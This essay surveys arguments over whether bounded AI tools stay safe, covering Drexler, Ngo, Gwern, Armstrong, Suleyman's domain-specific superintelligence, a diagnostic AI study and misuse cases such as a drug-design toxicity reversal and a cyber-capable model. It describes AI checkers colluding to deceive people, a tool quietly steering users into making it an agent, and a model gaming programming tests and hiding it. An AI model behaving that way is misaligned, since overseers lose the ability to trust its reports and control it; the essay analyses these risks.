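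Soares could accept most of this. He warned about giving the whole job to one powerful system with freedom to act. Drexler agrees that such systems are risky but denies that medicine needs one. Whether he is right depends on how well the divided arrangement performs, and on whether competition pushes developers towards the single agent anyway.

### Where human values come back in

Drexler's own conditions require some judgement of what people care about. Optimisation will actively reduce side effects only if the score counts them, and he wants the score to count those that matter to humans. Moving a test tube and releasing a virus both change the world, but the score has to treat them very differently.

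For this, he proposes models that predict human approval. Developers could train them on news, history, fiction, court records and moral philosophy, and on difficult cases that the public invents to fool them. A supervisor or another AI system would use the model's estimate of how people would react to a proposed action. If the model predicted concern but its prediction of approval was uncertain, the system could ask someone.

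This differs from the value alignment Soares wanted, in which the acting system itself is motivated by what people value. Here, the system that designs experiments keeps its small objective, and a separate approval model uses knowledge of human values to check its plans. Developers can test the approval model by itself, without wondering whether a larger system is using it to make a good impression.

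The check works only for consequences that someone has predicted. If nobody foresees that a new treatment will cause infertility, the approval model does not evaluate that effect. Drexler acknowledges that such models can be effective at judging a plan's intended consequences and still miss unpredictable ones. People also disagree about what is acceptable. Drexler thinks the criteria for acceptability may be relatively straightforward for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, where the classic problems of value alignment return.

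An approval model could also become a proxy objective. A planning system that searched for the plan with the highest predicted approval might find one that scores well only because of the model's mistakes. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, describes this failure in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers fit a reward model to those judgements and freeze it, and the language model can then learn to give answers that score well without satisfying the values behind the judgements. Drexler often gives approval models a supervisory role, which reduces this danger, but he also suggests building them into agents that choose actions by predicted approval.

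### Tasks Drexler leaves out

Drexler argues that some tasks remain dangerous even when the objective is simple. He describes a learning system with permission to read and write anything on the internet, whose objective is to maximise the net flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares will fall, then manipulate the news or crash a power grid to make them fall. Although its objective is a single number and it works only in finance, there is always more money to make, and events almost anywhere can affect the result.

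He has the same worry about autonomous corporations that maximise profit without constraints. He is also more cautious about systems with flexible, human-like skills than about those that prove theorems or design machines, because physical skills are useful on a battlefield and communication skills are useful for political manipulation.

These exclusions cover work that companies have strong reasons to automate. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo considers a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, so the company has little reason to keep that executive. Its narrow systems could then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with a goal like maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

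### When bounded systems work together

Drexler also grants that bounded systems can behave in unexpected ways when developers combine them. He sees no clear boundary between a collection of services and an agent, and calls for research into when a collection starts to act like an agent. But he thinks it would be easier to avoid bad combinations of stable parts than to control a general system that modifies itself.

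Systems meant to check each other might instead collude to deceive people. Drexler argues that designers can make collusion difficult by using many systems with different histories, information and roles. Some would propose answers and others would criticise them, and any one critic could expose a deception. Systems that keep no memory from one problem to the next would also have trouble sustaining a bargain. This is good engineering advice, but his argument for it includes no experiment. It also depends on the systems being different. He lists shared histories and objectives among the conditions that help collusion, and a proposer and critic adapted from the same foundation model would share much of their history.

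Ngo's main objection is about coordination. He argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also argues that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his critique, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work.

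In cancer research, somebody has to notice when a surprising trial result should change which tumours to model next, which experiments to stop and where to send the money. Ngo thinks an AI system doing this would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning skills and enough time to carry out complex plans. It could also call on all the other systems, so if it had goals of its own, it could use those systems to pursue them, even if each system was bounded.

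Drexler argues that the coordinating work can also be divided into separate tasks of choosing systems, supplying resources and monitoring quality, each with its own limits. A 2025 essay in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, is subtitled "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". Ngo anticipated this reply and thought the real disagreement was about how well a divided coordinator could compete with a unified one. That is an empirical question, and neither had a direct test of it in 2019.

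In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), Soares later argued that skill at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, goes together with behaving as if one wants things. He allowed that chess programs already show some of both, and apologised for the vagueness of the argument. If he is right, then when the research is divided up, the system coordinating it would be the part most likely to pursue goals of its own.

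Even a collection of services with no coordinator could drift towards Omohundro's subgoals, because useful software stays in use, competition improves technology, and services that people pay for gain resources. Drexler calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light. He compares them to the tendencies of an economy, which can acquire resources on a vast scale without having a will. The distinction is reasonable, but an economy that has no will can still do harm.

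### Fixed specifications for tools

Spizzirri's argument partly supports Drexler. He thinks a fixed specification of human values, whether a list of principles or a learned reward model, is often adequate for a tool that is bounded, task-specific and monitored from outside. But he argues that no fixed specification is enough to keep increasingly capable and autonomous systems aligned.

He gives three reasons for doubting fixed specifications. Facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and mercy can't be compared on a common scale. And an AI system can change the world until its instructions no longer fit. For example, developers might train an assistant to get users' consent before it takes important actions. If users grow close to the assistant, they may agree to things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still gets their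 consent, but that consent no longer protects them as the developers intended.

Spizzirri calls this combination the specification trap, and says it takes effect when a specification stops changing in response to the system it governs. In his view, retraining every month doesn't solve the problem, because the system still works towards a fixed target between updates. He thinks tools need only a correct specification, monitoring and containment, but autonomous systems need values that continue to develop through interaction with people. He admits that nobody yet knows whether this kind of development is achievable.

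The distinction makes good sense for chess. The rules establish who won, and they mean the same thing however well Stockfish plays. Drexler's medical systems rely more on the monitoring. Spizzirri warns that oversight can become a formality. A review board that approved every AI proposal would no longer supply the human judgement that Drexler's arrangement depends on.

Spizzirri offers much less support for his claim about tools than for his claim about autonomous systems. He cites experiments in which language models misbehaved after researchers gave them tools and more freedom to act, but these don't show that fixed specifications are adequate for bounded systems. One of his examples, a content moderation system, also fits poorly into his division between tools and autonomous systems. It may only be able to keep or remove posts, and people may review its decisions, so it can meet his description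 of a tool. But its task is to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and factual accuracy, so its developers can't achieve even task alignment without deciding how it should weigh those values.

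## The case for building only domain-specific superintelligence

Drexler argues that a very capable system could be safe if its tasks are bounded. Some people go further and want developers to build only such systems, not general superintelligence.

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, made a prominent version of this proposal in November 2025, when he announced a research team to pursue "humanist superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes this as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Such systems would "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy.

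### Suleyman's claim

Suleyman distinguishes containing an AI system, which means securing and controlling it, from aligning it, which means making it care enough about people that it won't harm them. He thinks a general superintelligence that kept improving itself would have to be both contained and aligned forever, and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He has not met anyone with a reassuring account of how to do this.

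A "more focused series of domain specific superintelligences", Suleyman writes, "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges". The claim is only comparative, and it is easy to accept for AlphaFold. But he doesn't explain which feature of a focused system makes it easier to contain. It could be that the system knows less, that it can do less, or that people approve what it does, and a system can have one of these features without the others. He still thinks narrow systems need good values, since he lists being "value aligned" among the basics that any humanist superintelligence must have.

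Two of his three examples aren't very narrow. One is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, and would push back when that was in their best interests. It would need to know about most parts of a person's life and judge what is good for them. The other is clean energy, where he expects AI to help with batteries, power grids, supply chains, carbon removal and fusion. These share a purpose but draw on many kinds of expertise. Only the third, medicine, looks like a single domain, and it is the one for which he offers experimental results.

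### A medical system built on general models

The results come from MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which they turned into interactive exercises. Each exercise starts with a few sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and too little oxygen in his blood. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

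A language model with the full case file answers the questions and supplies the test results. If the published case doesn't include a result, the model makes up one that fits the rest of the file, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was a wrong choice. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

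MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the most likely one. A fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and made the wrong diagnosis, at a cost of $3,431. When o3 played the panel, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and made the right diagnosis for $795.

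Nori and colleagues compared several versions of the system with individual models and with 21 doctors:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

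The doctors practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience, but they worked under unusual conditions. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because they might have found the published cases. They spent an average of just under 12 minutes on each case. They also saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. This difference probably didn't favour the AI, which tended to do better on those 56.

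Suleyman's summary of the experiment is too generous to MAI-DxO. He writes that doctors "max out at about 20%", but that was their average, and the best scored 41%. He adds that they need many more expensive tests, but the version of MAI-DxO that reached 85% spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors did. Only the version with a budget spent less than they did, and its accuracy was about 80%.

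The test also included no healthy patients, so it can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who has none. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that MAI-DxO is ready for clinical use. Their result is still strong evidence that AI can outperform unaided generalists on very hard cases, but it doesn't establish that the system beats the best specialists, which "superhuman" would normally require.

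MAI-DxO is much less narrow than Suleyman suggests. Nori and colleagues developed it mainly with GPT-4.1 and got their headline results with o3, both OpenAI models. They also tried it with models from the Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama families, and it raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. They didn't retrain any of these models, all of which are general-purpose and can also write software or discuss philosophy.

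Most of the diagnostic skill also comes from the general model. The best version of MAI-DxO scored about 66 points higher than the doctors, and o3 alone scored about 59 points higher, so the panel of imaginary doctors accounts for roughly a tenth of the difference. Nori and colleagues attribute the performance to breadth. They write that the leading language models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, while no human doctor can master every specialty.

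MAI-DxO is a specialised general model, with broad knowledge and a small action space. Because its knowledge isn't limited to medicine, the case for its safety has to rest on the surrounding software, which allows only questions, test orders and diagnoses, and on people deciding what to do with the results. Those limits could work well, but they have to hold against whatever general model is inside. Nori and colleagues count it as an advantage that hospitals could replace one model with another, but each new model would have different knowledge and behaviour, so the hospital would have to check the system again.

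### Avoiding a combination of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre analyses AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how wide a range of tasks they can handle) and intelligence (how well they perform them). He defines full AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the best humans in all three. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building it, and developers to build tool AI instead.

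Aguirre considers systems with only one of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) the least problematic. An automatic bidder in an auction is autonomous, but it isn't general or especially intelligent. A small language model is general but weak and passive. AlphaGo is highly intelligent, but only at Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he expects them to need a lot of management. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but isn't dangerous in the way a pet tiger is.

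This scheme accounts for MAI-DxO better than Suleyman's does. The o3 model inside it is general and highly capable at diagnosis, so the system has two of the properties. Its safety therefore depends on keeping its autonomy low. Aguirre would allow such a system, provided people stayed closely involved in its decisions.

He would also allow systems made of many AI components, in which only the whole is both general and highly capable. Like Drexler, he expects people to be able to monitor how the components work together. To the extent that a system acts by itself, he wants a guarantee that limits what it can do, stated as a justified probability of failure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already produce such figures, but nobody can yet do so for a large neural network. He calls using mathematical proofs to do this very ambitious.

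The main weakness of the scheme is that pushing hard on any one of its three properties tends to increase the others, as Aguirre admits in a footnote. In particular, he thinks it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. Driving, which sounds like a narrow task, shows how a demand for competence can lead to generality. A fairly small AI system can drive reasonably well, but he thinks driving reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world. For instance, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road needs to know that a child may follow it.

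Aguirre also expects many future systems to fall between narrow and general. A developer with a fixed amount of computing might use half of it to train a general model and the other half to make the model superhuman in one field. The resulting system would have superhuman skill in that field, supported by near-human general intelligence, and might avoid the strange mistakes that purely narrow systems make. But it would need only more autonomy to come close to the combination Aguirre wants to prevent.

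### Specialisation as a route to better performance

Suleyman and Aguirre both assume that choosing narrower systems involves some sacrifice. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that specialized systems will be better than general ones. If so, companies will have a commercial reason to build the narrower systems that Suleyman recommends for safety.

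Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, begin by arguing that human intelligence isn't general. They say people are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and can't see how much lies outside that range. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder's group replies that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

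Goldfeder and colleagues then give several reasons for expecting specialized systems to outperform general ones. The "no free lunch" theorem states that no learning method outperforms the others when performance is averaged over every possible problem, so a method can do well only if it suits the problems it is used on. Resources are also finite. If a system divides 100 units of computing equally among 10 unrelated tasks, each gets 10 units, but with 1,000 tasks each gets a tenth of a unit. Training on several tasks can also make a system worse at some of them when the tasks require conflicting changes to the same network. AlphaFold succeeded with a design and training process aimed at proteins, and Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also folded laundry could match it.

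This explains well why AlphaFold and Stockfish exist, but it doesn't extend easily to medicine. The theorem covers all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern, whereas real tasks have a lot in common. The argument about dividing computing power assumes that nothing learned for one task helps with another. In diagnosis, it can help to know about chemistry, travel and what people do when they are desperate for alcohol. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a shared structure can benefit from shared training, and MAI-DxO's reliance on general models suggests that this applies to medicine.

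The goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose isn't narrow either. They define superhuman adaptable intelligence as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. A collection of specialists could meet this goal, which would fit Drexler's picture. But a single system that could learn any skill within an hour would also qualify, even if it had only one skill now. Its present narrowness would offer very little protection. Goldfeder and colleagues make no claim about safety, so this isn't an error in their argument, but Suleyman can't adopt their conclusion unchanged.

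### Why tools might become agents

Even if developers build a narrow tool, they or its users may later give it more freedom. Discussion of this problem goes back to 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on it. Karnofsky argued that if programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can always choose the tool over the agent.

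Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that they often won't choose it, because agents are more useful. A person who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would usually be happy not to drive at all. The human step also limits how much a faster machine can help. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast:

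maximum speed-up = 1 / h

Profits in high-frequency trading depend on tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounted for half of a trading system's delay, speeding up the rest of the system could never make it more than twice as fast. A rival without an overseer would not have this limit.

People can also make the decisions worse. In "advanced chess", human players used chess programs as advisers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and the program checked for blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Losing the human supervisor does no harm in chess but matters more in a hospital or a bank.

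Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always just give answers. It can also choose which data to study, run an experiment to settle a doubt, look something up, or spend longer on a hard question. For example, a medical trial that adapts to early results can often reach a conclusion with far fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. MAI-DxO has a mild form of this advantage. It does well partly because it chooses what to ask next, and so takes a series of actions towards a goal.

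Gwern gives good reasons to expect more autonomy, but a system can gain autonomy while the range of actions it can take stays small. Choosing the next blood test makes a system more of an agent without giving it any reason or ability to act outside the clinic. Gwern mentions that YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from the results of its choices. The newer system was more of an agent, but it still only recommended videos.

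Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked with Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute, sees a danger even if nobody deliberately turns a tool into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anything else available. So for almost any goal, the best plan would be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. The plan might do this without saying so, by leading people to consult the tool constantly and follow its advice.

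Readers of the post objected that a tool with a finite instruction, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping, has no use for an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. He is right, but his argument assumes a tool that searches through plans for the world at large and understands what it could do with more freedom. MAI-DxO's final output is the name of a disease, which leaves no room for such a plan, though a system that planned a hospital's budget would have much more room. Armstrong himself called his case a toy example and said the real question was how far it generalises.

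The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers more recent examples. Its page *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model, sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers needed to pass the tests instead of solving the problem. Users reported that it sometimes hid this. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, and that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents.

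The cheating is good evidence that a model can fail at task alignment. It is weaker evidence of a general drive, since returning the expected answers is a shortcut within the assigned task. All the examples on the page involve general language models, so they are far more relevant to MAI-DxO, which contains such a model, than to AlphaFold.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler doubts that general agents have as much to offer as these arguments assume. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he considers a world in which AI systems are already good at developing other AI systems. Anyone who needed a new service, including one provided by an agent with a fixed job, could have it built. These services could provide everything that a self-modifying general agent would offer, and they would be easier to build and control. He concludes that the practical incentives for creating such an agent are surprisingly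 weak.

He agrees with Gwern that speed matters in missile guidance and financial trading, and he expects competition there to favour direct AI control despite the risks. But he distinguishes these tactical tasks from strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, there is less hurry, and people may disagree about what counts as success. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people can choose among them without giving up control.

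Gwern's own formula supports Drexler here. If a company's directors spend one day deciding on a plan that takes another 365 days to carry out, removing them would save less than 0.3% of the time. Advanced chess is a better objection, because humans choosing among excellent options still made the results worse. But in chess everyone agrees on what a good result is. A patient's choice of a less effective treatment with fewer side effects should not be counted as a human error.

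Drexler's reply is therefore convincing about who should set the goals, but less so about the thousands of smaller decisions between a strategic decision and its results. A manager who had to approve each of them would slow the work considerably. If the manager approved them all without reading them, the system would in effect be making the decisions. Gwern expects this to happen as people lose the skill to check what the machine proposes.

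His claim about weak incentives also depends on general systems being harder to build than a collection of services. Barnett's point about foundation models counts against this assumption, because turning such a model into an agent may take little more than connecting it to some software and asking it to continue until the work is done.

### What companies have built since 2025

AI companies did pursue general agents. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and that Google, xAI and Microsoft promoted agents in the following months. They also cite METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete by themselves, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*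 (2026) puts the figure at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, mostly on software tasks. Purpose-built systems such as Stockfish also kept improving, but they didn't displace general models or slow their development.

Microsoft is an especially useful case because its head of AI, Suleyman, had argued for building domain-specific superintelligence instead. On the day he published his essay, he told Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, that his team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world. He also said that Microsoft was pursuing, and should pursue, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve AI systems. This is hard to reconcile with his essay, where continual self-improvement is one of his main reasons for fearing general superintelligence.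 By November 2026, according to *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026), he was calling AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, while Microsoft was bringing AI agents to Windows 11.

In October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a general base model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Suleyman told employees that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took a quarter of the computing to train, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软AI负责人*, 2026). Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, told Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026) that the team builds frontier models and tunes them for specific industries. At a conference in November, Microsoft released seven models, including separate ones for code, cybersecurity, images and decision-making (gen-ai.news, *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026*, 2026).

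Microsoft sells specialised models, as Suleyman said it would. It is also training a large general model, and its superintelligence team specialises general models for particular industries. This may be a sensible way to make good products. But the simplest reason to think domain-specific systems are easier to contain is that they lack the knowledge and skills to do much else, and that reason doesn't apply to general models that have been specialised.

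Microsoft's draft rules for its models rely more on obedience than on narrowness. In September 2026, the company opened a public consultation on Microsoft AI's 37-page *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). The code should guide its models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). In an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts for future models.

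Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the document was published. These requirements are reasonable and address the behaviour Omohundro worried about. But they are for systems that might be able to resist a shutdown or find a way around a rule, and a domain-specific system such as AlphaFold doesn't need to be told to accept being switched off.

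### Making the choice stick

Suleyman acknowledges that competition works against his proposal. He writes that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and that preventing this will take coordination among companies and governments. Axios similarly wrote that Microsoft's approach could turn out to be more expensive or less efficient than its competitors'.

The strength of the pressure to build general agents depends on how much people would lose without them. Aguirre thinks they might lose surprisingly little. He argues that physics and medicine already have plenty of human experts, who could do a great deal with better tools. He also quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, as saying that GPT-4-era models could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained anything larger. Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases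 would come later, and considers this a real loss. But even if humanity would lose little by waiting, a country or company might gain a great deal by building general agents when others don't.

For that reason he wants governments to cap the total computing that goes into any AI system, initially at 10^27 operations, rather than rely on restraint. This would leave narrow scientific AI almost untouched. By his figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and AlphaFold about 2 × 10^20, so the cap is roughly five million times what AlphaFold needed.

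However, the cap is 50 times what GPT-4 needed, so it would also leave room for very capable general models. Aguirre recognises that computing is an imperfect measure of capability, and that better algorithms may force governments to tighten the cap. He therefore combines it with a liability rule. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would have to pay for any harm those systems caused, even if nobody could prove they had been careless. They could avoid this liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could reliably control it.

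This rule would give companies a financial reason to keep their systems narrow and to keep evidence that they did. Courts would then have to decide what counts as narrow. The maker of a system like MAI-DxO could point out that it only diagnoses diseases, and an injured patient's lawyer could reply that the model inside it is general-purpose.

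## The case that the main danger is how people use the system

Aguirre's liability rule would spare the developers of narrow or passive systems. But a system that only answers questions in one field can still do great harm if the wrong person uses it. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that expertise in a single dangerous domain is enough for a disaster. An expert who wanted to create a new biological weapon would need a model with powerful biological skills, but the model wouldn't need skills in other fields.

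The article accepts that some risks, such as people losing control of AI, depend on AGI. But because AI progress has been so uneven, it predicts that the first risks to whole societies will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

Drexler reaches a similar conclusion about his own proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He describes AI services as "neutral in their potential applications", so a world of well-bounded services would still give more power to people who mean harm. Someone could even use those services to build the kind of self-modifying agent he hopes to make unnecessary. He adds that the same services could help detect and stop such people, but he doesn't estimate which effect would be larger.

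### Why a better objective doesn't help

Omohundro's chess robot does damage because its goal leaves out most of what its makers care about. The result would horrify them, and a better goal might prevent it. When someone misuses a system, by contrast, they get what they wanted.

Suppose a program predicts how poisonous a chemical is. A drug company uses it to discard dangerous candidates, and a poisoner uses it to select them. The program gives both users the same correct number, so it is task-aligned in both cases. Making it more accurate would help the poisoner as much as the company.

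Value alignment can't make the program recognise and refuse harmful requests, because its only input is a chemical structure, which doesn't show who is asking or why. Training it on a different objective would only change the numbers it returns. If its developers made it give wrong answers about poisons, the drug company couldn't use it either.

A language model can do better, because people write to it in ordinary language and often reveal their purpose. It can refuse to help someone who mentions wanting to poison a neighbour. But honest and dishonest people also send identical requests. The maintainer of a free program and a criminal who wants to attack its users could both paste in the same code and ask the model to find its flaws. Even a model with good values couldn't tell them apart without knowing who they are.

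### The 2022 drug-discovery study

The best-known demonstration of dual use, in which one capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, began when Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory invited the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at a conference about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The laboratory works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The company had spent decades using computers to improve health, and its researchers wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, reproduces the first page of the resulting article by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Ekins.

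The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them. The score normally goes up if a molecule looks useful as a drug and down if it looks toxic. For the conference, the researchers reversed the toxicity term, so that predicted toxicity raised the score. In less than six hours on the company's own server, the software generated 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

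King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) notes that nobody made any of these molecules. "More toxic" is therefore only a model's prediction, and some of the new molecules might be unstable, very hard to make or less harmful than predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational methods for cancer drugs, clearly distinguishes predicted from demonstrated toxicity. The molecule-generator study showed how easily someone can redirect such a system and how many candidates it then produces, but it gave no experimental evidence that any of the new candidates is dangerous.

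One critic of the study, von Csefalvay (2022), called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" in *A different shade of grey* and remarked that the world already has enough of them. The objection is reasonable, because if an attacker's main obstacle is making and delivering a known poison, thousands of new candidates don't help much.

The study is better evidence about objectives than about weapons. The generator was a narrow system that optimized for the objective its users set, both before and after they changed it. The original objective even included a human value, since it penalized toxicity to protect patients. The researchers could reverse that penalty because they controlled the software. A good objective therefore does not protect against someone who can change it.

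Ekins and his colleagues left out details that could help an attacker, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. In later slides, Ekins still asks whether the study should have been done.

### From a design to a physical substance

A list of molecules can't hurt anyone until somebody makes one of them, which gives society another chance to prevent misuse. The 2022 article warned that many companies make chemicals to order and that few checks would stop them from making a new, extremely toxic one. Its recommendations, as listed by King's College London, include a hotline for reporting suspicious work and better ethical training for scientists. The article also suggested offering models through an API, which lets people use software on the developer's computers without receiving a copy.

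Biologists have worked on a similar check for longer. AI design models can propose new proteins or stretches of DNA, and a laboratory that wants to test one usually orders the DNA from a specialised company. The company can compare each order with sequences known to be dangerous and check who the customer is.

The idea is older than today's AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes a 2006 conference in Berkeley where some participants proposed that companies screen DNA orders and report suspicious ones to the police, but the meeting never voted on the proposal. A month later, a reporter for *The Guardian* showed why screening mattered by ordering a short piece of the smallpox virus's DNA for delivery to a house in London. Scientists had helped design the piece to pose as little hazard as possible.

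AI design models make screening harder because a new protein may not closely resemble anything on a list of known threats. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners reported in *Science* that screening software did not reliably flag harmful proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. The updated programs caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. As in the drug study, the team relied on computer predictions and didn't make the proteins.

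The episode shows that defenders can adapt but must keep doing so. It supports the advice in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) that companies selling DNA shouldn't be the only barrier. The article recommended that the whole synthetic biology industry, including firms that design organisms, know its customers.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Someone who misuses a biological design model still has to make something physical, whereas a hacker can directly use a program that exploits a software flaw. This is one reason Mythos Preview caused so much concern.

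In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

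Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix the flaws in their software before attackers had similar models, which it expected fairly soon. This reasoning assumes only that the model is good at its work and that some people want to break into computers, so it applies even if the model has no bad goals.

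The announcement came from a company with a product to promote, so outside evidence is valuable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills that people often treat as one, finding a flaw and writing an exploit (a program that takes advantage of the flaw).

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 benchmarks that mostly measure exploit-writing and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch AI, the model completed one of the institute's simulated network attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

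The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder than before. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

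Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Its practical advantage in finding them probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. That still matters because people have to check what the model reports.

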